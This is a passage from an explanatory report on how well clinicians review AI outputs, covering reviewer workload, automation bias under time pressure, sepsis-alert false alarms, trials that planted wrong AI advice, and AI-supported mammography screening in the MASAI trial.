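The time needed for review is the number of items in a shift multiplied by the time an adequate check takes. Suppose a nurse receives 60 drafted messages in a shift, and opening the record and checking the relevant facts takes 90 seconds per message. The nurse needs 90 minutes. If the rota allows only 30 minutes, the nurse can check 20 messages properly and send 40 unread, or spend 30 seconds on each. In either case, the hospital can still record every message as reviewed. The same calculation applies to insurance claims.

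AI assistance can lengthen or shorten the check. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* reports that two radiologists took longer with the software. The junior's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds per scan and the senior's from 89 to 103. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers' mean time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI assistance. Over 100 scans, the difference would add roughly 25 minutes for the junior radiologist in the first setting and save a reader about 70 minutes in the second. A hospital that plans its staffing around a promised time saving should therefore measure its own reading times. Even then, a faster reading could mean that the software helped or that the reader skipped part of the check.

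*Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI*, a systematic review, notes that shortage of time can become more acute when the AI's recommendation differs from the clinician's own judgement. A clinician who disagrees with an output has to work out who is right, which takes longer than accepting it. If a hospital allots review time based on the average item, reviewers will have too little time for these disagreements, where review could correct an error.

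In one project covered by that review, software could search an entire patient population for peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Staff could review only a few of the high-risk patients each week, and described difficult choices about whom to put first. In another project, physicians had little time to act on alerts about a patient's risk of dying within a year because they were treating the acute illness that had brought the patient to hospital.

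Reviewing fewer items can leave fewer errors. In the earlier example of a system that is wrong in 20 of 1,000 outputs, suppose that half of the errors fall within an identifiable group of 100 outputs, such as messages about drugs for patients with kidney disease. If the reviewer checks only that group, with the same detection and override rates as before, about seven errors remain in it and ten remain among the 900 unchecked outputs. The total is about 17, compared with 37 if the reviewer checks everything and 20 if nobody checks anything. The reviewer also has ten times as long for each item. This works only if the hospital can tell in advance where errors are likely, and if the unchecked errors are not the dangerous ones.

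### What time pressure does

The evidence that time pressure worsens automation bias is less consistent than is often assumed. AHRQ says that it does, Strong and colleagues list time-pressure effects among the safety concerns in the research they surveyed, and *MDEF-AI* cites a risk analysis that names time pressure as a primary cause, but none of the three measured the effect. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure reliance on AI in programming tasks, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools "robust". However, the experiments that varied time pressure, including two that *Offloading Score* cites, had less consistent results.

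The main clinical experiment comes from pathology. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. This estimate matters because some genetic tests are unreliable if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants first worked alone, then estimated the same images again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI system was real, and its cell detection was highly accurate on about half of the images and poor on the rest.

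The researchers counted how often participants who were right on their own became wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. Time pressure did not make this form of automation bias more common. It occurred in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and in the same number without it.

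The countdown increased participants' reliance on the software. The researchers measured how far each participant moved from their earlier solo estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. Whether greater reliance helps or harms depends on whether the software is right. Participants' estimates were closer to the truth overall with AI, and the countdown did not significantly change their accuracy.

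When participants did abandon a correct answer, their final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak, because each average comes from 19 estimates that varied widely, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

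The 7% figure is a share of all 560 AI-assisted estimates, including those in which the AI was right, so it does not mean that the experts caught 93% of the software's errors. As a share of the wrong AI estimates alone, it would be higher. The experts moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in 29. Judged by the 25% threshold, deferring to the software did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates became more accurate on average.

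Two further papers appear to draw on the same experiment, so they do not replicate it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data to estimate how much weight participants gave to the AI's estimate. The weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. If the AI's estimate had been 20 percentage points higher, the final answer would have risen by about 8 points without the countdown and 10 with it, a modest difference. Participants with more years of experience relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that they have checked the output.

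In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues examined confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice because it matches what one already thinks. Participants relied more on the AI's estimate when it was close to their own mistaken estimate. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this bias, but it appeared to weaken it.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment outside medicine, in which members of the public solved logic puzzles to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant followed.

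In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks of puzzles. Among those who saw the AI's answer at the start of each puzzle, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. The researchers noticed that people kept hurrying after the timers were removed, so they ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked either with timers throughout or without them. In that experiment, time pressure significantly increased overreliance when people saw the AI's answer first. None of the participants were clinicians, but if clinicians behave similarly, a quiet hour after a rushed one may not restore careful checking.

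Some of the conflicting results may depend on whether people saw the AI's answer before or after forming their own. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises two other experiments with non-experts. In one, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were more likely to move away from it when it was wrong. In the other, people made their own decision first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. In both, people with less time tended to keep the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own.

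On this account, time pressure leads clinicians to let more of the AI's errors through when the AI answers first, and to ignore more of its useful corrections when they judge first. The pathology result is consistent with this, because participants saw the AI's estimate as soon as they returned to an image. The explanation remains a hypothesis because no experiment with clinicians has varied both the time available and the order of the answers.

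Hurried clinicians can still benefit from AI. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 trauma clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly when an AI display summarised the patient's information and added a recommendation than when they had no AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. Everyone worked under a time limit, so the experiment does not show how the limit affected them.

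More time does not guarantee better checking either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), which used a non-clinical task, participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. This was a trend rather than a firm finding, but it is a reason to specify how reviewers should use extra time, such as by opening the original record.

These experiments also differ from work in a hospital. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are under pressure from the number of specimens they must get through, not from a countdown on each one. Their participants saw 20 images, and none of the experiments above shows how detection changes between the tenth and the hundredth case of a shift.

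### Alerts and false alarms

Alerts are the clearest example of high volume making review ineffective. Most flags for a rare condition are false, as with the mammography software described earlier, because patients without the condition far outnumber those with it.

The most widely studied example is the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, whose electronic health records many US hospitals use. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and an alert appears when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026 preprint). The model ran silently, so its scores did not influence care. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for initial evaluation,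 sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%.

Applied to 10,000 stays, those rates give:

- 330 patients with sepsis, of whom the model flags about 205 and misses 125;
- 9,670 patients without sepsis, of whom the model flags about 1,200;
- a positive predictive value of 205 out of roughly 1,405, or about 14.5%.

There are therefore about six false alarms for every correctly flagged patient. Sepsis was more common among patients over 69, at 7%, but the positive predictive value was slightly lower, at 13.7%, because specificity fell to 67.8%. Older patients without sepsis evidently resemble patients with sepsis more closely than younger ones do.

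Counting each patient once also overstates the model's performance, because nurses and doctors receive repeated alerts about the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed predictions hour by hour, counting one as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. If each alert took a nurse five minutes to assess, nurses would spend about two hours assessing alerts for every correct one.

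The alert also divides patients into two groups that need different kinds of review. About 85% of flags are false alarms, so a good reviewer dismisses most of them. But alert fatigue can lead reviewers to dismiss correct flags too, and if they dismissed one in ten of those, about 20 patients with sepsis would lose the benefit of the warning. Among the roughly 8,600 unflagged patients, the software misses sepsis in only about 1.5%, or 125 patients, but no alert prompts anyone to look for them, and its absence can falsely reassure staff. A ward can have both problems at once, since staff who are busy with false alarms have less time for unflagged patients.

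A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. Doctors may override a drug-interaction alert, for example, because the interaction is harmless at the prescribed dose or because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. To distinguish sound overrides from reflexive ones, reviewers have to examine the overridden alerts and decide which ones deserved action.

### Did the sepsis model improve?

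Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, earlier research on admitted patients had found that the model missed about two-thirds of those with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) and that about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have it (a positive predictive value of 12%).

Researchers often summarise the performance of such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from its own sites.

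The second version of Epic's sepsis model followed in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four US health systems, using 227,091 hospital encounters. When each version's threshold was set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value ranged across the health systems from 13% to 26% for the new version and from 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version performed better at every site and every threshold. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used the original.

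The improvement roughly halves the number of false alarms for each true one, but most alerts are still false. When Wong and colleagues assessed individual predictions over the next four hours, the positive predictive value was only 2% to 4%. The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases was also 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could receive far too many alerts or far too few.

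Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the new model's early scores for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Marsh, who arrived in the emergency department with low blood pressure, could easily have been one of them. Detection in such patients depends on staff noticing that they are ill.

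In the cases the model caught, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted as though they suspected sepsis, for example by ordering antibiotics. An earlier warning could help, but only if someone responds to it. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Tuttle and colleagues measured how clinicians responded, so their results show the burden the alerts create but not how many correct alerts staff dismiss.

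The two teams' findings also conflict on whether to silence repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend it, for example by suppressing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC for hourly predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm in a patient who later develops sepsis can suppress the alert that would have come at the right time. Silencing reduces interruptions, but a hospital that adopts it needs to check its own records for patients who developed sepsis while their alerts were silenced.

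## Whether clinicians reject wrong advice on diagnosis and treatment

Other researchers have measured the response that the sepsis studies left out. They planted errors in AI advice and observed whether clinicians followed them. Because they knew in advance which advice was wrong, they could calculate a detection rate, which hospitals can rarely do for their own systems.

How often clinicians reject wrong advice varies widely between studies. Intensive-care physicians in a simulation stopped 83% of unsafe drug doses. In an experiment with recorded heart sounds, one group rejected only 52% of the AI's wrong answers in the final round, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

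### Wrong diagnoses from an LLM

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led a trial that planted errors in advice from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose LLM. The trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written case descriptions. They could use ordinary medical references and choose whether to read ChatGPT's recommendations.

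Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. The others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the leading diagnosis alone were 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

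These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the flawed-advice group contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the other three was twice as large, or about 23 points on the overall score and 29 on the leading diagnosis, before adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger still.

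The size of the gap also depends on the marking scheme. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the plan on the AEA RCT Registry, gives two points each for the best leading diagnosis and a fully correct next step. The scheme reproduced in MedPath gives 18 points for the diagnosis and one for the next step. If the markers used the second scheme, the overall score mostly reflects the leading diagnosis, and the two results are nearly the same finding.

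Every participant had taken the AI course, so the trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The same group has since tested prompts intended to reduce overreliance (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

### False information or automation bias?

In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the trial shows the effect of false information rather than automation bias. A wrong but plausible diagnosis may make a physician do worse whether it comes from a machine, a textbook or a senior colleague. Researchers could attribute the lower scores to automation bias only if they showed that physicians accept an error more readily, or check it less, because it comes from a machine.

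The Lahore trial could not show whether automation bias or false information alone lowered physicians' scores, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. A third group could have received the same flawed recommendations under the name of a senior colleague. A larger drop in scores under ChatGPT's name would be evidence of automation bias, while an equal drop would mean that false information was enough to explain the result. The researchers could also have recorded how often physicians in each group consulted another source before answering.

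A comparison group without advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) includes such a group and compares how often clinicians with and without AI advice chose the treatments the AI had mentioned. When a study lacks this group, earlier LLM trials are a poor substitute because their results conflict. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, cite one trial in which LLM access did not significantly improve clinical reasoning and another, with 92 physicians, in which it improved decisions about tests and treatment.

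The remedy depends on why physicians accept wrong advice. If they trust machines too readily, a hospital can change how the software presents its advice. If any plausible falsehood misleads them just as much, changing the presentation will help less, and the hospital would need more accurate software or would have to give physicians information that exposes the error. LLMs might also mislead physicians more than older software does because they write fluently and confidently. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

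### An AI system that gets steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Unlike the Lahore trial, the experiment had a baseline for performance without AI. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were resident physicians, who practise under supervision, and 11 were more experienced.

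The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it became less reliable with each block of ten recordings. It was right nine times in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Participants could replay every recording as often as they liked.

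Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half worked under cognitive forcing, which meant they classified the recording themselves before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer. Their first answers show how well people did without the AI.

Participants' average accuracy after seeing the recommendation fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the rate at which they rejected wrong advice. Guessing between the two possible answers would have produced 50%.

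Cognitive forcing, which had people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, did not improve accuracy overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The answer-first group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate across the blocks. Their accuracy dropped after they saw the recommendation, so some of them changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

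The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the software. People in the cognitive forcing group became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no less accurate, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The advertised accuracy of 96% may have contributed. Nobody hurried the participants in this heart-sound experiment, so the result also fits an experiment described earlier, in which people who judged first were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had more time.

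Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Yet as a group they had rejected more than half of its recommendations in the last block. People can evidently reject wrong outputs one at a time without concluding that the system has broken down. A hospital that relies on its clinicians to report a malfunction could therefore take a long time to learn of one.

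Participants also lowered accuracy when the system worked well. In the first block, the AI alone was right 90% of the time, but participants who used it were right only 81% of the time. Each participant received nine correct recommendations and one wrong one, so participants must have rejected between about 10% of the correct ones (if nobody caught the wrong one) and about 21% (if everyone did).

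Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. A person working with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than a person alone. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block and worse than people working unaided in the other three.

The experiment exaggerates some conditions of a real malfunction. Real systems may fail more subtly or intermittently, whereas this one went from 90% to zero within 40 recordings. The mismatched displays appeared only in the last block, so nobody can tell how much they contributed to that block's result. Participants also had no patient to examine and no other test results. But they had no competing tasks or time pressure, either of which could make a malfunction harder to notice in a clinic.

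### Patient labels that the outcomes contradict

A clinician can also learn that software is wrong from what happens to patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians across two online experiments. The physicians treated 60 fictional patients for an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well or equally badly for both groups.

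In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest.

The physicians' treatment decisions helped to hide the error. On these averages, a physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others, so about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who counted only recoveries would conclude that the label was right. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, 70% of whom recovered regardless of label.

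The false label also led to fewer recoveries. The average physician withheld the drug from about 13 of the "lowly sensitive" patients. At the programmed recovery rates, treating them would have produced six or seven more recoveries.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 37% of those labelled "lowly sensitive". They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. The average physician left about 19 of the "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway.

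In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than those who considered it less reliable. General attitudes to AI made no significant difference either. A hospital that surveys staff about their trust in a system may therefore learn little about who will follow the system's mistakes.

The task was artificial, since the physicians knew only each patient's label and outcome, and the researchers did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. Participants came from an online recruitment platform and stated their own profession. Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human source. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier version with members of the public, which did not explicitly describe the labels as the work of an AI. The two versions tested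 different people, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the argument that false information can mislead people whatever its source.

### Explanations and biased models

One proposed remedy is to have the software show its reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with deliberately biased AI models in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. In one example, the AI highlighted the areas of a chest X-ray that it treated as relevant to pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models could mislead clinicians even when they showed their reasoning.

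Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the study, explains that a model can learn a shortcut from its training data. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, for example, the model may learn to treat being female as a sign of low risk. A highlighted patch of lung would not reveal this, because it does not show how much the patient's sex affected the answer. A clinician may agree that the highlighted area is relevant and accept a conclusion based on the shortcut.

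The result raises a concern about the FDA's Criterion 4, which exempts some software from device regulation if a clinician can review the basis for its advice. A clinician can review the software's explanation, but the explanation may omit the part of the reasoning that is wrong.

### Extreme doses in intensive care

Clinicians did much better in an intensive-care simulation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward at Imperial College London, with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw an AI system's recommended doses and could revise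 the prescription. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop a machine from giving the AI's doses automatically.

The researchers invented the AI's recommendations. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two that were unsafe because they called for far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure.

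The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases in which a physician asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. No senior doctor took part in those decisions, though Festor and colleagues reasonably assume that one would usually have rejected the dose.

The 29% rate of stopping safe recommendations matters more when errors are rare. In the simulation, one in three recommendations was unsafe. If only 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved the same way would stop about 17 of the unsafe ones and 284 of the safe ones.

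Stopping a safe recommendation is not always a mistake. Before they saw the AI's advice, the physicians had chosen very different doses for the same patient, and there is no agreed best dose for sepsis. Some of the 29% may therefore have been sound disagreement. A physician who rejects a safe dose can also prescribe another safe one, so the patient is worse off only if the AI's dose would have been better.

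The unsafe advice still influenced physicians' own prescriptions. Festor and colleagues measured how far each physician moved from the original dose towards the AI's, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. The average noradrenaline dose shifted more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, although the fluid dose shifted less. A physician could therefore refuse an extreme dose and still prescribe more or less than before. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would give a colleague a chance to correct them.

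Junior physicians (under five years of intensive-care experience) asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the researcher playing the nurse made up to three attempts to change the physician's decision. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, stopped an unsafe dose and then agreed to let it go ahead. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but these cases show that a colleague who trusts the software can persuade a physician to reverse a correct rejection.

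The researchers also tracked where 19 of the physicians looked. These physicians looked at the AI's screen more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but they paid no more attention to its explanations. The screen showed four kinds of explanation, including a prediction of how the dose would affect the patient's risk of death and a list of the data that most influenced the recommendation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* notes that the explanations appeared at the same time as the recommendation, so physicians did not have to search for them. In this simulation, physicians seem to have recognised most unsafe doses without help from the explanations.

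Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe doses may have inflated the detection rate, because extreme doses are easier to spot. Other features of the simulation probably raised it too. The physicians had as much time as they wanted and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time. The researchers also asked them outright whether they would stop each recommendation, a question they may never be asked on a busy ward.

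### What makes an error visible

The table compares the four experiments for which detailed results are available.

| Task | Participants | Wrong advice | What they could check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from written cases | 44 physicians with AI training | Three of six cases, for half of the physicians | Case description, medical references | Overall score 11.6 points lower with flawed advice |
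| Heart sounds | 48 physicians and final-year students | One in ten at first, all ten at the end | The recording | Participants rejected 58% of wrong advice in the last block |
| Treatment by AI label | 223 physicians | Labels unrelated to the drug's effect | Outcomes of earlier patients | Physicians gave the drug much more often to "highly sensitive" patients |
| Intensive-care doses | 38 intensive-care physicians | Two of six patients | Chart, monitor, mannequin, their own first dose | Physicians stopped 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe advice |

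The size of the error is probably the most important difference. An intensive-care physician knows the usual range for a dose, and the physicians in the simulation had just chosen a dose themselves, so they could see how far the AI's dose was from theirs. A heart sound is either normal or abnormal, and the wrong answer looks as reasonable on the screen as the right one. In the Lahore trial, the researchers deliberately made the wrong diagnoses subtle. The difference between 83% and 58% therefore does not show that physicians are better at checking treatments than diagnoses. To test that, researchers would have to plant errors of similar size in both.

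If software recommended ten times the usual dose of noradrenaline for Ellen Marsh's low blood pressure, a doctor or nurse would probably stop it. If the LLM ranked pneumonia first when she had heart failure, the list would look sensible because pneumonia can also cause a cough and a patch on an X-ray, so the doctor would need a reason to doubt the ranking.

Expertise may help, but the evidence is mixed. The intensive-care physicians were working in their own specialty, while only about a tenth of the heart-sound participants were cardiologists and nearly half had no professional experience. The labelling experiments used an invented disease, so medical knowledge could not help. Within the heart-sound trial, however, experience did not affect the results, and senior intensive-care physicians did not stop significantly more unsafe doses than junior ones. Both experiments had small samples,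 which could hide a moderate benefit. In the mammography study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, experience reduced the harm from wrong AI readings but did not remove it.

Reviewers need access to the patient's data, but they also have to use it to form a judgement they will keep when the AI disagrees. The intensive-care physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They probably recognised the error by comparing the AI's dose with the judgement they had already formed at the bedside. The heart-sound participants in the cognitive forcing group also formed a judgement first, but many abandoned it. They could replay the recording, but this helps little when a clinician is unsure what the recording means.

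These two results suggest that deciding before seeing the AI's advice works best when the clinician's own judgement is well founded and the AI's error is large. They do not prove it, because every physician in the intensive-care simulation chose a dose before seeing the AI's. Without a comparison group that saw the AI's dose first, it is impossible to tell how much this helped.

How clinicians read an LLM's answer may also matter. Rahdari and colleagues asked 12 clinicians to think aloud as they worked through complex written cases with AI tools. The clinicians gave the LLM detailed patient information but used it mostly to look up facts or confirm what they already thought. They scanned the answer, picked out one detail that supported their view, and moved on.

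A clinician who reads in this way could easily miss an error in the rest of the answer. The habit is more dangerous when the LLM and the clinician make the same mistake, because the clinician takes the agreement as confirmation. The pathologists described earlier similarly relied more on the AI's estimate when it was close to their own wrong one. If the LLM disagrees, a clinician looking for confirmation may ignore a useful correction.

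The clinicians engaged more critically when the researchers changed the form of the exchange. In one version, the LLM played a specialist, and the clinicians had to send it a formal clinical note. In another, a visual display laid out the AI's reasoning so they could inspect and compare its parts. Rahdari and colleagues did not measure how many errors the clinicians caught, so the study offers a possible explanation for missed errors but no estimate of how common they are.

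Written cases also make checking easier in one respect, because someone has already collected the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of LLM advice have used fixed cases or structured tasks. In its own experiment, software made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. Such early advice could influence which facts the physician collects. If a suggestion of pneumonia led Marsh's doctor not to ask about swollen ankles or breathlessness when lying flat, the record would lack the evidence for heart failure.

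## Reading medical images with AI

Wrong advice from AI might change the questions a doctor asks in a consultation, but it cannot change a mammogram, which is complete before any software analyses it. Breast screening also makes review easier to study in other ways. The radiologist decides only whether to recall a woman for more tests. Biopsies then show which of the recalled women have cancer. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, show some of what the radiologists missed. Screening programmes include enough women for very large trials. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, so researchers could give AI a defined role in an established routine.

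Measured error rates for AI in mammography depend on how long researchers follow the women after screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, covers six studies that reported these rates. Two of them included only cancers found at screening, so a cancer that everyone missed was counted as a correct negative. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 39 months of follow-up for 115,973 British mammograms. The first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7%, compared with 54.1% for Google's AI system. Both figures are low partly because long follow-up includes cancers that may not have been visible at screening.

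### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

1. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
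2. Examinations that score 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those that score 10 go to two. The second radiologist can see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologist knows the score from the start but first reads the images without any marks.
4. If the score is 8 or above, the radiologist then turns on marks that highlight suspicious regions.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers the case to a consensus meeting. For the top 1% of scores, the instruction is to recall her unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

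Radiologists see the software's marks after forming a view, as in cognitive forcing, but they see the score beforehand. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence them, expecting radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew the risk was low and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high. The same influence works against a woman whose cancer receives a low score, and only one radiologist reads her images. In earlier retrospective studies, the software gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10, which marks high risk. The rest would have gone to a single radiologist who knew that the software had not rated them high-risk, although many may have been impossible to see.

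The table shows what radiologists found among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The software failed to score another 306 examinations.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The radiologists were particularly useful for removing false alarms. They recalled 189 of the 490 women with the very highest scores, and 136 of them had cancer. The positive predictive value was 28% for the software's flag and 72% for the recalls. Recalling all 490 women would have raised total recalls in the AI group by about a third. This early analysis could not show whether any of the other 301 women had a cancer that the radiologists missed.

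*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, in *The Lancet*) gives the trial's main result. The counts of cancers, recalls and readings below come from an earlier analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
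| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

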